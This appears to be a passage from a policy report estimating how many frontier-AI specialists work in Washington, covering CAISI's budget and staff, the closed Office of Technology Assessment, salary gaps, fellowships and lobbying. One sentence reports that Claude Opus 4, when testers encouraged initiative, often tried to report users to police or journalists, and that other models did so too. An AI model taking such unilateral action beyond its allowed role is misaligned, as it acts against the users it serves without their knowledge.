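The first figure depends on the British headcount, which may be too low. AI Directory, a weaker secondhand source, reports that the British institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone. If the British institute had 150 people, CAISI could have had almost 50. CAISI's budget makes that unlikely unless its staff cost much less than the Institute for Progress estimates, so about 30 is a reasonable figure.

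Some of the 30 work in CAISI's San Francisco office. The number may also have fallen. In December 2025, NIST was inviting experts to join as employees or guest researchers, but by 30 September 2026, three weeks after the alarm in Congress began, none of the six teams was hiring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had lost staff and had no permanent leader. The White House had removed one director in April after four days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

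In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials, a tenth of the office's staff of 30, to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would still count as specialists in Washington and might have more influence at the White House, but CAISI would have fewer people to test models.

### What others say it needs

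Almost everyone who has published a figure wants CAISI to be several times larger.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| Its fiscal 2026 budget, including the loan | about $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| A "limited" CAISI, according to the Institute for Progress | $26 million |
| The White House's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
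| The UK institute, inferred from press comparisons | $80–90 million |
| An "equipped" CAISI, according to the Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's own estimate | about $100 million |
| A larger "CAISI+", proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million |

The "limited" version could run basic tests for the most serious risks but could do little work with industry or other countries. The "equipped" version could do everything that Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to the office. The Institute for Progress estimates that the office's main work would cost $52 million, enough to pay for nearly 150 people at $350,000 each.

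The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff, so the two plans call for offices of similar size. It would also cost $155–275 million to set up. Much of the difference in cost comes from a computing facility that could keep out foreign intelligence services. CAISI would need such a facility to hold a company's model on its own machines, because a thief who copied the model could run it without the company's safeguards.

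These estimates support each other less than they appear to. The Institute for Progress used the British institute's staffing as a benchmark, and the federation cites British funding for context. All the estimates also come from people who want the office to grow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had less reason to call for growth, but he told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", though he did not name a sum.

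The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI as Britain does. That comparison is weak, because testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs about the same in either country, whatever the size of the government's budget.

Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a basis in law would allow it $20 million a year, a fifth of what he thinks it needs. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million in committee, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer reports instead that a House rule blocked larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because they would have exceeded a $20 million ceiling. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. The White House had already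 requested $7 million more than the bill would allow.

### The British comparison

The UK institute's annual budget appears to be $80–90 million, or £60–68 million at the exchange rate used by the New York Times. ABC News describes CAISI's $10 million for the year as about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies $80 million. Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if the comparison is with the $15 million. The Times compared CAISI's $10 million with the £360 million (about $480 million) of government money behind the institute, but the £360 million is a total that would last between five and six years at these budget levels.

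The gap is about to widen, because the British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%.

The British institute's extra staff seem to make a difference. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported flaws privately. The British staff work in London, where they can brief a minister at short notice, but they don't make up for a lack of staff on Capitol Hill.

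### The rest of the government

The government also employs specialists outside CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The group had grown by May 2026. Many of its members are probably specialists in something else, such as pathogens or nuclear weapons, whom their agencies call on when a model needs testing. If each of the five bodies outside Commerce has five to ten people who mainly follow frontier AI, that adds 25 to 50. The NSA may well have more, but it doesn't publish that sort of figure.

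Nearly every congressional office has an aide who covers technology, usually along with several other subjects. Few of these aides can spend most of their time on frontier models. If each of the 26 founding members of the House's AI safety caucus had one aide who spent a quarter of their time on the subject, that would equal six or seven full-time jobs. Committee staff might add another five to ten.

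Congress also has its own research agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and advises Congress, has a science and technology team that has reportedly grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team covers all of technology, from vaccines to satellites. If 5% to 10% of its work concerns frontier AI, it contributes five to ten specialists, and the Congressional Research Service perhaps a few more. On that assumption, the congressional total is between 15 and 35 people.

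Fellows are outsiders whom a programme places in a government office or a think tank, usually for a year or two. The best-known programmes are run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose funding has caused a dispute, and TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees. Fellows matter more than one would expect from their number, because a fellow may be the only person in an office with time to read a technical report. A reasonable guess is that 10 to 30 of them work mainly on frontier AI at any one time. Counting everyone a programme has placed would give too high a figure, because it would include people who have left and people who worked on biotechnology or privacy.

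### Adding it up

Outside government, the Washington organisations on McAleese's list account for 20 to 48 people, without CAISI. Seven others that he left out (the four think tanks, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) might have 5 to 15 each, or 35 to 105 in all. The companies also have specialists. If five developers each have three to eight people in Washington working on frontier risks, they would add 15 to 40, not counting their lobbyists on taxes, copyright and chips.

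| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI staff in Washington | 15 | 30 | Budget and British comparison, less the San Francisco office |
| Other agencies | 25 | 50 | Guess of 5 to 10 in each of five bodies |
| Congressional aides and research agencies | 15 | 35 | Guesses about how staff divide their time |
| Fellows | 10 | 30 | Guess |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 55 | 150 | McAleese's list, plus guesses for seven that it lacks |
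| Companies | 15 | 40 | Guess of 3 to 8 at each of five developers |
| Total | 135 | 335 | |

The guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, so the total is probably nearer the middle of the range. A few people, such as fellows at think tanks, may be counted twice, and some small groups are surely missing from the table. The think tank row accounts for almost half of the uncertainty (95 people out of 200), which could be reduced by counting the names on those organisations' staff pages.

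One person's account of Washington, from soon after the first chip export controls in 2022, fits the low end. After about a year and a half there, this person knew 10 to 20 people fairly well who worked on AI policy full-time or mainly because they wanted better AI policy, and had met about 100 more once or twice. Newcomers rarely meet everyone in their field, so there were probably more than 120 then, and the field has grown since.

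### What changes with the definition

The number of AI specialists in Washington depends on the definition, and people can choose one to support a claim that the city has almost no experts or that it is full of them. Only a few dozen people personally test frontier models for the government. Most of those whom outsiders can count work for CAISI, some of them in California. If a specialist is anyone whose duties include AI, counting one aide in each congressional office gives 535, and adding the Government Accountability Office's team brings the total above 600. Including agency officials who buy chatbots, write rules for using them or check them for bias probably brings it into the thousands.

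Job titles have become an especially unreliable way to tell who follows frontier AI. Since Trump's order on the phrase "super intelligence", NIST has described its engineers as "SI research engineers".

The middle definition, people who mainly follow frontier AI and its risks, is the most useful for judging how much expert help policymakers can get. It still overstates that help, because it includes think tank analysts who write about chip exports and may never have examined a model, as well as CAISI engineers who examine models daily but may never meet a member of Congress. The number of people who both understand the test results in detail and regularly explain them to policymakers must be well below 200.

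These figures all predate September 2026. The surge has probably raised the numbers outside government first, since a campaign group with new donations can hire within weeks. Inside government, the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force all hold other senior jobs, and CAISI had stopped recruiting. Congress could quickly raise the number inside government. If the House creates a select committee on AI in January with a staff of 20 or 30, the committee will be about as large as CAISI and will try to hire many of the same people.

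## Why there are so few specialists

Congress was short of technical staff decades before it had to compete with AI companies for them. The companies have since made the shortage worse by paying more than the government can and by keeping much of the knowledge about frontier models to themselves. The White House has also let its science office shrink. But thousands of people apply for technology policy fellowships, so a lack of willing candidates can't be the whole explanation.

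### The office that Congress closed

In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that members had to take "a great deal on faith" when the executive branch brought them technical decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* also quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who pointed out the same year that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of advice.

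The office worked mainly for committees, whose chairs could request studies for themselves or for the senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. The staff brought in contractors and outside experts, put drafts through peer review, and published reports that laid out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought listing options suited Congress better than the consensus recommendations of the National Academies, because members often "do not want to be told what to do".

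The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 publications in 23 years, including background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. During the office's last decade, Congress capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. Its final full-year budget was $21.3 million. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts that at $45 million in today's money.

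The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the closure as part of House Speaker Newt Gingrich's drive to cut legislative staff. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill, argued that the OTA duplicated other agencies, though he admitted it had "done a good job". He thought the Congressional Research Service and the agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could take over anything essential. OTA staff disagreed, writing in *The OTA Legacy* that the GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes and the research service supplied quick information, while the OTA did deeper technical analysis.

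Critics also complained that full assessments could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress had sometimes already decided. Some Republicans thought the office was biased, especially after it published a sceptical study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff in 1984 of setting out to discredit the programme. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, replied that the shield plainly wouldn't work as claimed and that the staff had only reported this. A revived office would probably face the same accusation if it told a president that AI companies could not control their models.

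Congress never repealed the law that authorised the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final spending act contained no money for it. Congress had been building up a substitute at the GAO, which published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. That substitute then became a reason not to revive the OTA. When Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study its need for scientific advice, the academy's panel did not evaluate bringing back the OTA. Panel member Michael McCord explained that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

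People keep proposing successors anyway. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, proposes a Technology Assessment Service. Zach Graves, who has argued for a new office since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year.

The closure explains less of today's shortage than admirers of the OTA suggest. If a tenth of the office's 143 staff followed frontier AI, Congress would notice those 14 people, but they would add only about 7% to the estimated 200 specialists in the city. The old law also bars the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff probably couldn't test models themselves.

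The complaint that the OTA was too slow is less serious than it looks. The OTA also gave briefings and wrote short memos while it worked on its long studies. Germany kept its parliamentary equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

### Fewer aides and more mail

The committees that used the OTA's reports were shrinking as well. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites a 2017 count by the Congressional Management Foundation, which found that House committees had lost 50% of their employees since 1985 and Senate committees 20%. The two agencies that Packard expected to absorb the OTA's work had also shrunk, the GAO by 41% and the Congressional Research Service by 29%. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* makes the same point.

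Committee staff learn a subject partly by preparing hearings, and the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. Email also greatly increased the number of messages that members' personal offices received from constituents. Because office budgets were fixed, offices that hired aides to answer these messages had less money for policy aides.

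All of these figures predate ChatGPT, and the GAO has since more than doubled its science team, so they don't measure how well staffed Congress was in 2026. But they show that Congress's shortage of expertise isn't specific to AI. An aide who covers AI, broadband and satellites would be overstretched even if AI companies published everything they knew.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that Congress has chosen to have so few specialists. It sets its own budget and can make its support agencies any size it likes, at a cost that is trivial next to total federal spending. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue with them. Unlike the other explanations, Kosar's also accounts for staff shortages in subjects where companies aren't competing for the same people.

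### What the companies pay

The pay gap is easiest to see in model testing. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, compares salaries at NIST and OpenAI. The best-paid role in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget request for AI evaluation had a salary of $164,000. A job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus equity, which can be worth more than the salary.

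The two employers also want the same people. Egan and colleagues point out that designing a good test of a frontier model takes much the same expertise as training one, and training pays better.

The government has no shares to offer, but matching the salaries would not cost much by federal standards. The middle of OpenAI's range is $285,000, which is $121,000 more than the NIST role. Paying that difference to all 30 or so people at CAISI would cost about $3.6 million a year, and somewhat more if most of them earn less than $164,000 now. Congress would have to change the pay rules as well as provide the money, because the general federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, although some special posts paid more.

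Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. The institute has a larger staff than CAISI, which suggests that pay matters, but it also has a larger budget, so it's unclear how much. With its present budget, CAISI could match AI companies' salaries only by employing fewer people.

Pay is a good explanation for why an engineer would choose OpenAI over NIST, but a weaker one for why a committee has nobody who can read and summarise a technical report. Far more people can do that than can train a model.

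The best-known recent move from government to a company doesn't clearly support the pay explanation either. Dean Ball was a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the main drafter of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. He left that summer for a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. About ten months later, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team called Strategic Futures, which would try to anticipate the policy problems the company would face in six to twelve months.

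Dean Ball gave access to information as his main reason for joining OpenAI (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution). He said he had good contacts in Washington but could not "get beyond these abstract intuitions without actually being inside the lab itself". Pay may also have mattered, since people seldom give money as their reason for taking a job. But he had already left the government when OpenAI approached him, and a higher federal salary would not have let him see what the company's researchers were working on.

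### What officials cannot see

By default, federal officials know roughly what a developer chooses to tell them about its frontier model. Without the company's consent, they can't examine the model before its release, read the full results of internal safety tests, or learn how the company's staff are using an unreleased version. Egan and colleagues call this "a public problem in private hands", because the government is responsible for national security but companies hold most of the technical knowledge.

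According to Ball, Anthropic had early versions of Mythos in January 2026, three months before it announced the model. He expects many of the most important decisions to be about models that companies use internally, such as how much to let a model help build its successor. Most government rules apply when a company releases a model, so those decisions could come before any rule applies.

For a little over a year, the government did require developers of the most powerful models to report regularly on their work. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Critics said that Biden was stretching a defence law to regulate private companies in peacetime. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The legal authority behind it lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress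 had not renewed it a month later.

Companies still share information voluntarily, but they can suffer for being candid. Anthropic disclosed that when testers encouraged Claude Opus 4 to take initiative, it often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to cooperate with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

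Employees of AI companies could fill some of the gap, but existing whistleblower laws protect them much less when they report a danger that breaks no law than when they report fraud or other illegal conduct. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to protect employees who report such dangers, but it had not advanced by November.

This secrecy probably reduces both the number of specialists outside the companies and how much they know. People who want to understand the newest models have a strong reason to join a company, because outsiders have to rely on published documents and contacts. Ball's move fits this pattern, though it is only one case. If he remains in Washington, he is still one of the city's specialists, but he now answers to a company that the government may need to oversee.

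Egan and colleagues' own evidence also shows the limits of this explanation. They write that once a frontier model demonstrates a capability, the same capability reliably appears soon afterwards in models that anyone can download. Outsiders can then study it, though a little late. The companies also lack some of the expertise they need. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024, because judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes knowledge that the government keeps secret.

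Congress may also have more power to get information than it uses. The dormant OTA law lets the office's board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so a revived OTA might be more useful for obtaining companies' test results than for adding 14 people to the count.

### The people who left

When Ball left the White House science office in the summer of 2025, it had 25 or 30 staff. Former employees had told him it had about 150 under Biden, which would mean it had shrunk by around four-fifths. The office covers all of science, so most of the lost posts had probably never involved frontier AI.

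The cut still left AI policy depending on very few people. Ball told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that after Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in May 2025, much of its technology work moved to the science office, and anything "vaguely AI-related" went to him by default. Ball left within about three months.

Ball argues that the smaller office accomplished considerably more than Biden's, because a large staff spends its time on turf wars. A ten-person biosecurity team and a ten-person biotechnology team, he said, would fight over who handled which issues. He may be right that 25 people can write a plan faster than 150, but unlike writing a plan, tracking what the models can do never ends. By June 2026 Ball himself was saying that officials' lack of context for frontier AI was partly to blame for the government's abrupt restrictions on an Anthropic model.

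The wider cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 also threatened AI staff. The administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees, usually people in their first year or two in a job. Agencies had been recruiting AI specialists since Biden's 2023 order, so many of those recruits would have been on probation and easy to dismiss.

But CAISI, the government's main testing office, was never large, so departures can't explain why it is so small. Egan and colleagues think the money committed to it in fiscal 2024 may have been closer to $6 million than to the $10 million Congress provided. Losing a few people does more damage in an office that small. The turnover of directors in 2026 may also have put off candidates who could work for a company instead.

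### People or posts

A lack of candidates does not seem to be the only reason for the shortage. More than 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists' Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Some of them may have wanted to work on other subjects, and applying for a fellowship is a smaller commitment than taking a government job. But if only one in ten was both serious about frontier AI and good enough for a junior post, that would be 370 people, more than the highest estimate of the number of specialists in all of Washington.

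There were few jobs to apply for. Even CAISI wasn't hiring at the end of September 2026, though members of Congress had demanded that month to know more about frontier models. A fellow whose year ends when so few jobs are open may well leave for a company. Kosar approves of fellowships but wonders why Congress depends on the technology industry and private donors for brainpower "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

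Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". He said congressional aides come to him with only the instruction that their boss wants to do something on AI. His think tank runs a fellowship that trains conservative staff in AI policy, so he has an interest in describing such people as scarce.

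He is probably still right about them. Every administration screens political appointees for loyalty, and Ball recalled interviewers testing whether he could predict Trump's position on an issue and defend the prediction. A Republican White House therefore recruits from people who both understand frontier AI and support the president. Congressional offices also tend to hire from their own party. Even if the country has hundreds of good candidates, a Republican senator or the White House might consider only a few dozen of them.

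The two accounts can both be true if they describe different jobs. Washington seems to have more applicants than posts for junior analysts, but it probably has too few experienced engineers who can test a model, will accept a federal salary and can pass a political or security screening. The shortage of junior posts also worsens the shortage of senior people, because someone who never gets a first job in government won't be there to run an office ten years later.

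Agencies could get around part of this by borrowing experts. Egan and colleagues suggest using federally funded research centres, which are independent institutions that work mainly for the government and have access to its sensitive data. There are 44 of them. Under one proposal from the 2026 fellowship, four centres would check models against the NSA's classified benchmarks, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. Borrowing experts could therefore cost more than CAISI's whole budget.

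Outside government, private donors largely decide which posts exist. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that donors favour research over advocacy, citing an estimate that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in 2025. It attributes this partly to status, since researchers can point to papers and citations, while someone who spends a year changing officials' minds has little to show for it. It also argues that donors consider a second group redundant if it makes the same argument as the first, though officials often need to hear an argument several times from different people before they believe it.

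His evidence is thin. The 3.6 figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that failed to get funding, so he and the post's author both have an interest in the conclusion. Donors also have a good reason for caution, which he acknowledges, because clumsy advocacy can turn one party against a whole subject, while a weak research paper only wastes money. And moving money from research to advocacy wouldn't by itself create more specialists. More of the existing ones would spend their time explaining AI models in congressional offices, and fewer would be left to study them.

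## What reliance on a small circle does to the advice policymakers get

Few congressional staff follow frontier AI closely, so members depend on outsiders for advice they can't easily check. Some critics say foundation-funded experts have steered Congress toward remote dangers, and others say companies have steered it away from regulation. Both groups assume that outsiders change lawmakers' minds, but there is a good argument that outsiders mostly help lawmakers do more of what they already wanted.

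### A bill in a week

Suppose a congressman comes back from a briefing on the Hugging Face attack and tells an aide, who also covers broadband and satellites, to have an AI bill ready in a week. House lawyers will turn her outline into legal language, but she has to tell them which models the bill covers, what developers must do and who will check that they comply. On Monday she phones the one specialist she knows. He sends a two-page summary, a definition of "frontier model" and the names of two colleagues. By Friday she has a bill, a list of likely cosponsors and answers to the obvious questions.

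Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that most lobbying consists of giving research, political intelligence and labour to members who already agree with the lobbyist. They assume that influencing policy takes effort, that offices have little time and staff, that members care about several issues but not equally, and that lobbyists specialise. Under these assumptions, lobbyists do best by helping their allies. This explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, and why think tanks with no votes or campaign money to offer still get meetings. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, also find that the idea of lobbying as an exchange of favours "sits at odds with a large body of evidence".

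The effect depends on the form the help takes. Suppose an office has 50 hours of staff time a week and always spends a fifth of its time on AI. If a lobbyist gives it ten hours' worth of finished work, the office in effect has 60 hours. It spends 12 of them on AI, only two more than before, and the other 48 on everything else. But if the lobbyist offers one hour of help for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's ten hours become 20. Hall and Deardorff think this matching grant is closer to real lobbying, because a lobbyist needs someone inside the office to work with. A good enough offer also leads the member to move an assistant to AI from another subject, which then gets less time.

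The congressman may sincerely want the bill that results. Hall and Deardorff worry that groups able to pay for such help get more of Congress's effort, even if no member does anything improper.

Their theory fits less well when a member doesn't yet know what he wants. They expect lobbyists to avoid uncommitted members, who might waste the help, but a congressman who wants "something on AI" is undecided about nearly everything except the topic. Haas (1992) describes this situation better in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence. He defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Officials turn to such experts when they are uncertain, often after a shock. The experts explain the problem, help officials work out their own interests, and narrow the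 options.

When the specialist sends the aide the definition, he narrows her options. If he thinks hacking is the main danger, his definition may leave out a model that is dangerous only in biology, and she is unlikely to notice. In a larger field, a rival would probably point out the omission to her, but in this one, his two colleagues may have helped him write the definition.

A small circle also has advantages. A policymaker gets an answer the same day from someone who will need her trust again, and the text is coherent. Haas notes that when experts split into factions, officials tend to settle technical questions on political grounds. But his theory explains how experts can gain influence more than how often they do. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on epistemic communities had covered only groups of scientists and single cases.

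### The charge against the fellowships

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and gave nearly $3 million to support its first fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and gives much attention to risks of human extinction.

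Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the choice of subject mattered a great deal because Congress might attend to AI only once.

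Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Raji argued that licences would protect both companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the foundation played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who didn't share its worries. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to charity. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

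The denial about screening is the weakest part of the reply. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. But Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the influence as covert, because Horizon named its fellows and their placements on its website.

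### What the fellows worked on

Politico asked the six congressional offices it named as hosts about their fellows:

| Host | What the office said |
|---|---|
| Senator Young | The fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, with "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired him or her |
| House Science Committee | The fellow worked on the committee's AI priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
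| Senator Heinrich | The fellow worked under senior aides, and the senator decided policy |
| Senator Blumenthal | The office would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing |
| Senator Rounds | The office did not respond |

These answers are thin, and each office had reason to play down a fellow's influence. Blumenthal's office, the most relevant one, declined to answer. Still, at least two of the six fellows seem to have worked mostly on something other than extinction or licensing. This is what one would expect from Hall and Deardorff's arithmetic, because an office can assign a fellow to whatever it likes, which makes him closer to ten free hours than to a matching grant.

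The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* found that most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and one worked on space. TechCongress, an older programme, has placed 140 technologists, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them worked on rural broadband and an antitrust report, and another on research grants for small businesses. Neither programme has published a full record of its fellows' assignments.

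Congress's later record is a better test of the charge. It passed the Take It Down Act, which dealt with a present harm, in 2025, and had passed no law on frontier capability risks by December 2026. If the fellows were meant to push present harms off the agenda, they failed. But Congress also passed no broad law on bias or privacy, and nobody can show whether it would have passed one without the fellows.

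Senators heard from sceptics too. At a Senate forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" in late 2023, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI" to the fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In her written testimony, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she also cautioned that an international scientific panel on AI might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment".

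Conservatives later repeated the charge for a different purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extended it from Horizon to journalism that Open Philanthropy funded. In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". Critics told Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that the attack was a distraction from growing public concern. In 2023 the charge had come mainly from critics who wanted tighter rules for existing AI, but the White House was using a similar one to argue against rules.

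### What companies spend and tell Congress

Companies have more money than the fellowships and a more obvious stake in AI policy. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to disclosures cited by Transformer. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, which for Meta and Google includes much besides AI, so they are an upper limit on what the companies spent lobbying on AI.

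Foundations also have a lot of money. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It also gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, in 2019 and 2021. That $97 million is more than twice what Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025, though it was for years of research rather than lobbying.

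Companies also know things that nobody else can tell Congress. If the aide with a week to write her bill gets a briefing from a developer, the briefer may be the only person she meets who has used an unreleased model. Even if everything he tells her is true, she won't know what he left out. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts but earns money from the chip sales that export controls restrict. His organisation co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These trips may be the quickest way to learn what the models can do, but the companies choose what visitors see.

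AI companies can give some advice without risk to themselves. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* pointed out in April 2026 that they can propose sweeping policies, such as OpenAI's ideas about tax reform and a four-day work week, knowing that Congress will probably ignore them. The companies can later claim that they warned Washington.

Election spending is larger than the developers' lobbying, and much of it funds messages that never mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the super PAC, Leading the Future, planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach to regulation. Its backers included OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival group that supports stricter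 oversight. In 2023, critics quoted in Politico had said OpenAI and Anthropic benefited from the same agenda. By 2026, Anthropic and one of OpenAI's founders were funding opposite sides, so the industry was no longer a single source of advice.

### Two doubters who wrote bills

The best-known evidence that companies had changed policymakers' minds came from Politico's 2024 reporting on a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta. The campaign's message was that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Lawmakers who doubted the need to regulate frontier models that year included Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out, and Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies.

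It's hard to tell how much of this was due to lobbying. If lobbyists seek out allies, IBM may have talked to Obernolte because he already had doubts. Lieu's shift from alarm to doubt is better evidence of persuasion, but it was also reasonable at the time to ask what specific harm a law would prevent.

Despite their doubts, both men introduced bills in July 2026, Obernolte the FRONTIER Act and Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act. Obernolte had accepted that frontier models need their own rules, but his bill contained no licences, so he hadn't abandoned his earlier objection to them. His bill would also override some state laws, which is close to what Leading the Future wants. Judging by these two members, lobbying may have slowed concern about frontier risks, but it didn't outweigh the incidents of 2026. It may still have shaped the kind of law Obernolte was willing to write.

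### Whether specialists share their mistakes

Raji told Politico that the people Open Philanthropy funded were "so homogenous in their ideology". Their careers also overlapped. Jason Matheny founded the Georgetown centre, worked in the Biden White House and then ran RAND. Jeff Alstott worked with him at the White House and also moved to RAND. In 2023 both men recommended licences for advanced AI, as did Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy had funded the Georgetown centre, RAND and Scharre's organisation.

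RAND and the Georgetown centre said that funders did not control their conclusions. Funding can produce agreement without such control. A foundation can fund people who already share its concerns, giving them more time to write and testify than their critics have. Training programmes also bring specialists together. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists connecting with a network of experts among the benefits of its fellowships.

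Agreement is only a problem if the specialists' errors are related. A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters. If *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, their average view is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

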